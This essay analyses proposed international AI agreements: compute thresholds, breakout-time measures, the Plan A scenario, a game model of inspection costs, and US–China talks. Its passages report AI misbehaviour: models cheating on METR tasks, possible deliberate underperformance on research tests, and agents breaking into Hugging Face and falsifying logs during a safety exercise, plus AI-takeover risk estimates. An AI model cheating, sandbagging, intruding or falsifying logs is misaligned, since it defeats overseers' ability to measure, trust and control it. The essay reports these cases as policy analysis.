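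Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory. This is fairly practical because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine needed to produce those processors. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would search for them using sales records, interviews, whistleblowers, satellite images and electricity data. They also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, which use enough power to hide a data centre's consumption.

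The table gives their estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two main thresholds, and their schedule for registering them.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Governments register it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
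| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The schedule doesn't quite fit the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed one per cent of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in 12 days.

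### A ban or a first filter

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty in which crossing the compute threshold leads to an examination instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and examine larger models during development. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If an institute judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure its developer paused.

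Scholefield and colleagues don't give a number for their threshold. The proposals they reviewed range from 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, in a treaty drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10<sup>25</sup>, from the campaign group PauseAI.

Legal thresholds are mostly higher. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Joe Biden's executive order of 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with the same initial threshold, in 2024. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10<sup>26</sup>. DeepSeek's V3 is below all these thresholds, but MIRI's agreement would have banned its training.

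These thresholds are hard to compare because they trigger different things. If the threshold is too low, an audit rule makes the developer of a harmless model pay for an unnecessary audit, while a ban stops anyone from using the model at all. That is a reason to start bans at a higher level than audits, but MIRI's ban starts lower than the EU's extra duties because MIRI thinks that setting the threshold too high could kill everyone.

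The conditional treaty relies less on the compute threshold and more on the examiners. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature, and quote the British institute's statement that such tests can't currently certify a system as safe. MIRI's objection to limits on capability also applies here, since an examiner may find a dangerous capability only after the model has acquired it.

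### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better data, like better methods, reduces the compute needed for a given capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *a* each year. After *t* years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP achieves what would take 10<sup>24</sup> × *a*<sup>t</sup> today. It therefore matches one of today's 10<sup>26</sup> runs when *a*<sup>t</sup> = 100, which gives:

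t = ln(100) / ln(a)

Estimates of *a* vary widely. MIRI's draft uses 3, from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about 3 to 4, including one by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates roughly 6. As a check, the paper looks for models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any before them.

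MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a similar approach for models from 2023 to 2025, fitting a separate trend for each level of capability. The median trend was 16× per year, but an average weighted by the author's judgment was 60× per year.

| Yearly improvement | Source | Years until 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP matches today's 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
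| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| About 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 |
| About 10× | Epoch AI writer's best guess | 2.0 |
| 16× | MIRI, median trend | 1.7 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 |

The people who made these estimates put little faith in a single figure. The Epoch AI writer gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, which would put the date between 1.2 and 6.6 years away. MIRI's author expected about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. Both kinds of trend often rest on only a few models, and developers may tune their models to do well on the tests.

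*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may explain most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If this explanation is right, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow gains in efficiency, and its threshold would last longer than the table suggests. But the paper extrapolates to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP from experiments that went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup>, and it leaves out improvements in data.

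Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another invention like it could make a threshold obsolete with little warning.

### Compute the threshold doesn't count

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, can make a small training run produce a much more capable model. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. MIRI's draft defines a training run as computing that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the compute an existing model uses to generate training data for a new one would apparently not count as part of the run. The coalition could leave distillation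 off its list of approved methods, but that list applies only above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, as "reasoning" models do, and a limit on training does not cover this. Barnett sees a partial safeguard, since anyone who needs a great deal of extra compute may have to use a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. He estimates that the leading downloadable models are about a terabyte in size, which would fit on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster of that size.

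A violator could also divide a training run among many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s contain about a thousand chips, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 12 days if splitting the work didn't slow training. In practice it does, because the sites have to exchange data over slower connections, but companies keep publishing ways to reduce the slowdown. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so the arrangement would be illegal if undeclared, but it would be hard to detect.

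### Ways to keep the limit effective, and their costs

Several proposals would lower the threshold as methods improve. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could keep an outdated limit in place.

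The limit might also have to fall quickly. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the ban would have to drop in two years from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the level where supervision now begins under MIRI's draft. To give the same assurance, the limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two within a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think this may be impossible and would in any case be wrong. If negotiators planned for a threefold yearly improvement and got a tenfold one, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years. Lowering the threshold also does nothing about models that developers have already trained.

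Restricting research could slow this decline. A limit on compute would encourage researchers to look for efficient methods by making them more valuable, as Goodhart's law suggests. MIRI's draft therefore allows the coalition to ban or supervise work on more efficient general-purpose training, training across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI progress for more than a few months.

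Restricting research has considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call it "normally a bad idea". Governments would gain power over what scientists may publish and teach. It would also be hard to separate permitted from forbidden work, since a cheaper way to train a medical model might work for a general one. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Barnett points out that tracking human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

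Governments could also cap the number of chips. MIRI's draft allows the coalition to limit yearly production, and Scher and colleagues considered banning new AI chips or destroying existing ones. With fewer chips, a violator would have less computing power for training, distillation or running a model for longer, and other governments would have more time to respond. But the same chips run useful services, and Scher and colleagues decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing those services. A cap also doesn't help with hidden chips, and better methods would still make each remaining chip more useful to a violator.

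### What compliance would show

If inspectors confirmed that every known cluster had stayed within the limits, governments would know that nobody had used those chips to train a much larger model. That would be valuable because larger training runs have been the main source of more capable AI. Governments would also have a count of the chips and some experience of inspecting each other's data centres.

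Compliance with a compute threshold would be weaker evidence of how dangerous the permitted models are. A specialised model may be dangerous with much less compute than a general one, which is why Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Compliance is also little evidence of what people do with models trained before the agreement. Scher and colleagues were willing to leave these older models in use because, in August 2025, none seemed capable of contributing much to superintelligence. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. Developers would be training more capable models in the meantime, so someone would have to judge again whether to leave those in use.

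A violation would be hard to interpret too. A company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would break the agreement unless it had an exemption, even though MIRI considers far larger models safe so far. The draft assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have a simple rule to apply and wouldn't need to prove intent. But the draft also lets governments move from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a violator's work, and Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force. Before going that far, a government would want to know whether it was dealing with a careless company or a secret state programme, and it couldn't learn that from the compute figure alone.

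## Time to dangerous capability as a measure of AI agreements

A compute threshold doesn't measure how close the permitted models are to dangerous ones. In September 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, proposed setting limits so that a skilled and well-funded team that broke the agreement would still need two to three years to get from permitted AI systems to dangerous ones. The writer took the idea from the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its combined limits on uranium and centrifuges meant that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, a period known as breakout time.

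A ban on dangerous models alone would not give inspectors enough time to catch a violation. AI systems already help researchers build their successors, so a violator could use a harmless model to build a dangerous one before inspectors found out.

The proposal describes danger in two ways. It first mentions AI that could take control from humans by itself or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks. When it sets the target of two to three years, it refers to AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus. A model might become able to help design a virus long before or long after it could run AI research. Governments would therefore need a separate estimate for each danger and would have to base the limits on the shortest.

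Governments could adjust both the capability of the permitted models and the number of chips one owner may hold. For example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a given cap on chips might leave a violator about as far from a dangerous capability as permitting only Anthropic's less capable Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. The JCPOA made a similar trade between centrifuges and uranium. The authority in charge would also tighten the limits when circumstances changed. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority could order developers to delete the most capable permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, the authority couldn't recall it, so it would lower the cap on chips.

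The author wants the actual time to dangerous capability to be at least one year, because large institutions react slowly, but aims for two to three years because the estimate could easily be wrong. Aiming for three years and getting one would be acceptable, but aiming for one year and getting four months would not. The author admits the figures are somewhat arbitrary.

The author estimated that in September 2026, AI that could fully improve itself was only one to two years away, so the world already failed this test. The author was therefore inclined to delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models. But the best downloadable models were only six to eight months behind, so at the same pace, deletion would lengthen the time to between one and a half and about two and two thirds years. The rest of the time needed would have to come from reducing the number of chips. Deletion is also hard to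 verify, because a secret copy of a one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a more detailed agreement called Plan A. The project is a forecasting group, but it presents the plan as a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They put a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts, use those AIs to work out how to make more capable ones safe, and resume in 2040.

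Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two governments would check on each other. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and they estimate something like a breakout time for the rest. If China hid 1.5 per cent of its chips and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, they think China would need more than a decade to build AI that improved itself fast enough to give it a decisive advantage.

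One of the plan's co-authors still sees a considerable risk from secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about a 20 per cent chance that one overtakes the agreement or gets on course to do so. The agreement's collapse is a bigger worry, with about a 50 per cent chance that it breaks down or seriously weakens in its first ten years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, the planners give Plan A or something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

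Plan A also makes a collapse more dangerous in one respect, because both countries keep building data centres. It favours progress through more chips over better methods, since inspectors can guard chips but ideas leak. If the agreement ended, both countries could use the extra chips to race much faster than before. To reduce this risk, the plan would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would destroy its own before the other could seize them.

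### How a rival catches up during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to ask how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause like Plan A's. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind.

The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead and there is a lot to copy. It slows as the gap closes, and near the end the follower has to rely on its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

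In a simple version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed:

catch-up time = (1 / δ) × ln(1 + δG / a)

G is the gap, a is how much of it the follower's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Suppose the gap is 100 units and the follower starts by covering 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if the pace held. If 13.3 of those units come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, then δ is 0.133. Once half the gap is closed, diffusion adds only about 6.7 units a month. The formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months, twice the original six-month lead.

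Now suppose both countries pause for a year before the follower starts to cheat. The gap is still 100 units, but the follower has more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would be twice as fast, at 6.8 units a month instead of 3.4. It would catch up in about eight months.

Gan's full model adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, though comparing only the two countries' best AI models would show no change.

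The LessWrong proposal would have the same problem if it let chips accumulate. If research capacity doubled every year, as Gan assumes, work that would take three years for a violator that started when the agreement began would take about 17 and a half months for a violator that started two years later. The limits would have to tighten even if nobody discovered a better method.

### When inspections cost more than they are worth

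Gan then asks when both countries would keep the agreement. The model gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time. If the other country finds out in time, it starts racing too, and the cheater gets 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of timely detection is high enough:

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

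This gives p of about 32 per cent, which is the chance inspectors need of finding the violation before the follower catches up. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
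| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Each country gets 1.0 without an agreement, so neither will accept one that leaves it with less. Complying adds 1.5 to that before monitoring costs. Monitoring costs 27 times the expected number of findings a month (the third column), so each country will pay for at most 0.056 expected findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need a response window of 6.89 months to have a 32 per cent chance of success. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, after which both countries would be better off racing than paying for enough inspections.

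Different assumptions move the date a long way.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which both countries would choose the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months | 10.9 |
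| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

Equal safety research helps by making compliance more valuable. Gan lowers the assumed chance of a catastrophe while both countries comply from 10 to 6.8 per cent, so each is willing to spend more on inspections. In the last row, the follower catches up in 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, but an agreement could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

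Gan's standard is much weaker than the response-time test for Iran, which asked whether other governments could catch a violator and stop it in time. Gan's standard requires only that a country expect to lose more than it gains by cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68 per cent chance of catching up undetected. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for, inspectors would have only a 49 per cent chance of finding a violation in the first 12 months. A government that feared a single successful violation would be unlikely to accept those odds.

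### How much of this is assumed?

The 12-month catch-up time is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimated that the United States was four to eight months ahead of China and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The same article supplied a length for a full-speed takeoff, 18 months from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and a 75 per cent chance that a takeoff this fast would end in AI taking control. The AI Futures Project offered the last two numbers as examples and said it was highly uncertain about both.

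Gan chose the rate of diffusion to fit the lead and the catch-up time. At that rate, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured. Gan also writes that no evidence guides the values the model puts on a country's survival and on strategic control. Gan assumed the cost of monitoring too, as well as the 12-month window in which a follower could respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead would be decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

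The general result needs fewer assumptions. If the gap stays fixed and the follower's research capacity keeps growing, its catch-up time must fall. The length of the takeoff hardly affects the date (a 36-month takeoff gives month 19.1), but the risks matter far more. In the main example, Gan assumes that governments see a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, whereas the chance is 80 per cent in the simulated takeoff. At that level the leader would rather wait than race in response to cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable in the first six months. The agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, avoiding a race is worth so little that both countries would give up almost immediately. The main result therefore holds only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections but would still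 race in response to cheating.

Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of the times in the table. This is a reason for concern about the plan, but Gan's main example differs from it in two ways. The example stops AI development when AI can automate machine learning engineering, much earlier than Plan A would. It also has one country clearly ahead, whereas under Plan A both countries raise the ceiling together and make the resulting AIs available to everyone.

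Gan has a separate version for countries that are equal in both capability and compute. Neither has to catch up, so the result depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never works. If it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, until month 22.8. None of these is close to five years, so Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or some other change in the terms.

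Gan's 12 months and Plan A's "more than a decade" measure the time to different levels of capability, so they need not conflict. Gan's follower only has to reach a level the leader has already reached, and it can copy most of what it needs. A secret project under Plan A has to go beyond any existing AI while using a small share of the chips.

Gan counts a secret advance as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the main example, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the 36-month pause ends, the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. Whether the advance succeeds therefore depends on what the follower could do with a temporary lead.

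### Compared with uranium

Analysts of uranium enrichment agree closely enough on the end point to calculate the time needed to reach it. Kuperman and Nephew disagreed about how much uranium a bomb needs, but both could enter their own figure and a known number of centrifuges into a formula that engineers have used for decades to run enrichment plants. Readers could therefore see which assumptions made their estimates differ.

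Estimates of the time to dangerous AI capability have no agreed end point, and the LessWrong author, the AI Futures Project and Gan each use a different one. Estimates also need to allow for AI speeding up its own development. The LessWrong author contrasts this with uranium, where the second half of the material takes as much work as the first. That is true of the amount of uranium but not of its enrichment level, since most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done once uranium is enriched for reactor fuel. A violator can therefore be closer to a weapon than it seems with uranium too, but the formula shows exactly how much closer.

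Gan has to assume the corresponding relationship for AI. In Gan's model, research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. This table uses Gan's formula to show how long the leader would need to reach the top if it started the 18-month takeoff and continued at full speed.

| Position on Gan's capability scale | Months remaining |
|---|---|
| Bottom: AI automates machine learning engineering | 18 |
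| One quarter of the way | 7 |
| Halfway | 3 |
| Three quarters of the way | 1 |
| Top: AI outperforms top scientists in every field | 0 |

If evaluators placed a permitted model at the bottom of the scale when it was a quarter of the way up, they would overestimate the remaining time by 11 months. IAEA inspectors can measure enrichment with instruments, but nobody has an instrument for this scale. Nobody can check the factor of ten either, because no AI has gone through the takeoff.

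### Where is a model now?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% chance of success. In June 2026 METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The strictest scoring gave the lowest figure. METR did not consider the results robust.

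The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that range would represent about a year and a half of progress. This is longer than the breakout time the JCPOA was designed to provide, even though the figures describe a model that already existed. Even an exact time horizon wouldn't show how close the model was to being dangerous, because a model that can finish long programming tasks may still be unable to help someone make a virus.

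An agreement would also give people a reason to influence the measurement. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might deliberately make their models do badly on tests of AI research if a high score would bring stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on research tasks and reviewing how the company developed them. Under the LessWrong proposal, a high score could lead to an order to delete the model, so a company would have even more to gain from a low one.

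Forecasts of the next stages vary widely, even within the AI Futures Project. Its members' median dates for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers range from 2027 to 2030. Gan reports the project's forecasts for the length of the takeoff that follows, from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Under each forecast, there is at least a one in ten chance that the takeoff will last longer than the 36 months Gan uses as a slow case. The forecasters work together and share a model, so the range among experts in general is probably wider.

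A margin of two or three years doesn't look excessive given this uncertainty. It may even be too small, because the author chose it to allow for an error of about a factor of three.

### Can it still rank agreements?

Breakout estimates for Iran were more reliable for ranking proposals than for predicting how many months a breakout would take. Estimates for AI can likewise rank some agreements, even without a reliable number of months. If two agreements differ only in how many chips or how strong a model they permit, a violator would need longer to reach a dangerous capability under the stricter one, because the violator would start with less computing power or a weaker model.

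The measure works less well when one agreement is stricter about models and the other about chips. Suppose agreement A permits a strong model, and a violator with its allotted chips would need 24 months to reach dangerous capability. Agreement B permits a weaker model, from which a violator would need 40 months with the same number of chips, but it allows twice as many chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the time under B is 28 months and B is safer than A. If it grows in direct proportion, the time under B is 20 months and A is safer. The trade between GPT-6 and Fable 5.0 in the LessWrong post depends on how research speed grows with compute.

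Gan's model has a similar problem when it is used to compare ways to slow the follower. Restricting the follower's chips mostly slows its own research, while protecting the leader's methods slows diffusion. If the leader is six months ahead and the catch-up time is 12 months, cutting either the follower's research or diffusion by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months. If the leader is only four months ahead, cutting diffusion adds about twice as much time as cutting the follower's research, and if it is eight months ahead, the opposite is true. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months includes both cases, so a negotiator can't use it to choose between restricting chips and protecting the leader's methods.

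Negotiators could estimate the time to dangerous capability under each agreement, using a range of assumptions, and see whether the ranking changes. If one agreement gives more time in every plausible case, they can prefer it on this measure even if they don't trust any of the estimates. If the ranking changes, they know which assumption to investigate.

Terms that lengthen the time to dangerous capability may make an agreement worse in other ways. Plan A's planners faced this problem when deciding how much AI research to publish. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38 per cent of total progress if companies published all their training code and algorithms, and about 7 per cent if companies kept the code secret and let auditors send out almost nothing. Secrecy is clearly better if the only measure is how long a violator would need. But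 the paper also estimates that openness would give outsiders about 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions, while the strictest secrecy would give them essentially none. The planners recommend openness, even though it would help a secret project, because they want many independent people to be able to check whether the permitted AIs are safe.

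## Judging AI agreements by the institutions and relations they create

Nobody can reliably measure how close a permitted AI model is to a dangerous one, so an early agreement may well set its limits in the wrong place. It could still be worth having if it provides governments with inspectors, officials who know their counterparts, shared definitions and a habit of reporting accidents. These could make it easier for governments to correct the limits or agree on stricter ones.

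This is the political standard applied to AI, and it amounts to a claim about what a weak agreement leads to:

value of a weak agreement = D + (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>) × V

D is how much the weak agreement itself reduces the danger, and V is the value of a strong agreement later. The chance of getting the strong agreement is q<sub>1</sub> if governments sign the weak one first and q<sub>0</sub> if they don't. When the limits are very weak, D is close to zero, so whether the weak agreement is worth signing depends almost entirely on whether q<sub>1</sub> is higher than q<sub>0</sub>.

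*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, comes close to arguing that it is. It says that "investments in verification today can shape the political possibilities of tomorrow", because states often can't accept a deal they have no way to check. Its example is the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually allowed the INF Treaty. This example only partly supports the argument, because Soviet policy had to change first.

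*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, discusses a short pause in AI development before a long moratorium. It predicts that researchers would settle many open questions during the short pause, when there would be "substantially more political will" and more people working on them. But governments that had agreed to any pause would already have considerable political will, so the pause might be more a sign of that will than a cause of it.

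Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, want strict limits from the start. They ask "Why not wait and pause later?" and answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They are arguing against waiting rather than against hotlines or inspectors, but their reasoning also counts against accepting a weak agreement now in the hope of a strong one later, because V falls to zero if dangerous AI arrives first. The weak agreement could also make q<sub>1</sub> lower than q<sub>0</sub> if politicians use it to tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

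### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the September talks as their first AI dialogue. The Geneva meeting led to no second round, so a single meeting is weak evidence of a lasting institution.

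Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and each government published a short statement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to do so again in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither statement limits any model, chip or weapon.

The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but MIRI's draft treaty reserves "superintelligence" for AI capable of destroying humanity. If the two governments ever promise to restrain superintelligence, they will first have to say which meaning they intend.

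A working channel would need institutions inside each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. In a recent example from VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A similar break-in at a Chinese company would be the kind of incident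 Triolo described, but might not cause enough harm to meet Chan's standard.

By 17 November the governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that nobody had explained what they would contain, when the two governments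 would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He may not count a deal between two governments as globalist regulation.

The other result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in two ways in one interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that both sides agreed a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing its own target. There is no text to settle which version is right, because neither government put the understanding in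 a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither has explained how it would work. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi asked more generally for AI to remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

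By December the dialogue had produced meetings, a plan for a channel and some spoken promises. The clearest evidence of a political effect would be an alert that embarrassed the government sending it, for instance if Beijing told Washington about an accident that American intelligence had missed. New reporting laws written to supply the channel with information would also be evidence, because a government has to put effort into them at home.

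Use of the channel during a quarrel would be better evidence than use in a calm period. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such calls. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its AI chip restrictions, but Trump and Xi would probably have met anyway, because they also had trade to discuss and were attending the same regional summit.

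Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. He also told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two governments would allow. If he is right, the dialogue reflects the state of relations more than it improves them. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

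### Promises by the AI companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, according to NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reports that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

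An accord without legal force can still change a company. An external auditor can ask questions that employees might not want to raise, and a board committee makes particular directors responsible if something goes wrong. But appointing them isn't strong evidence that the accord changed anything, because the company may already have had similar arrangements under another name. The evidence would be stronger if an auditor found a fault and managers delayed a profitable product to fix it, or if Congress later turned the terms into law.

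The accord could instead make a stronger agreement less likely. Prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for weeks, so the companies had a reason to sign something mild. Legislators might then decide that a law is unnecessary.

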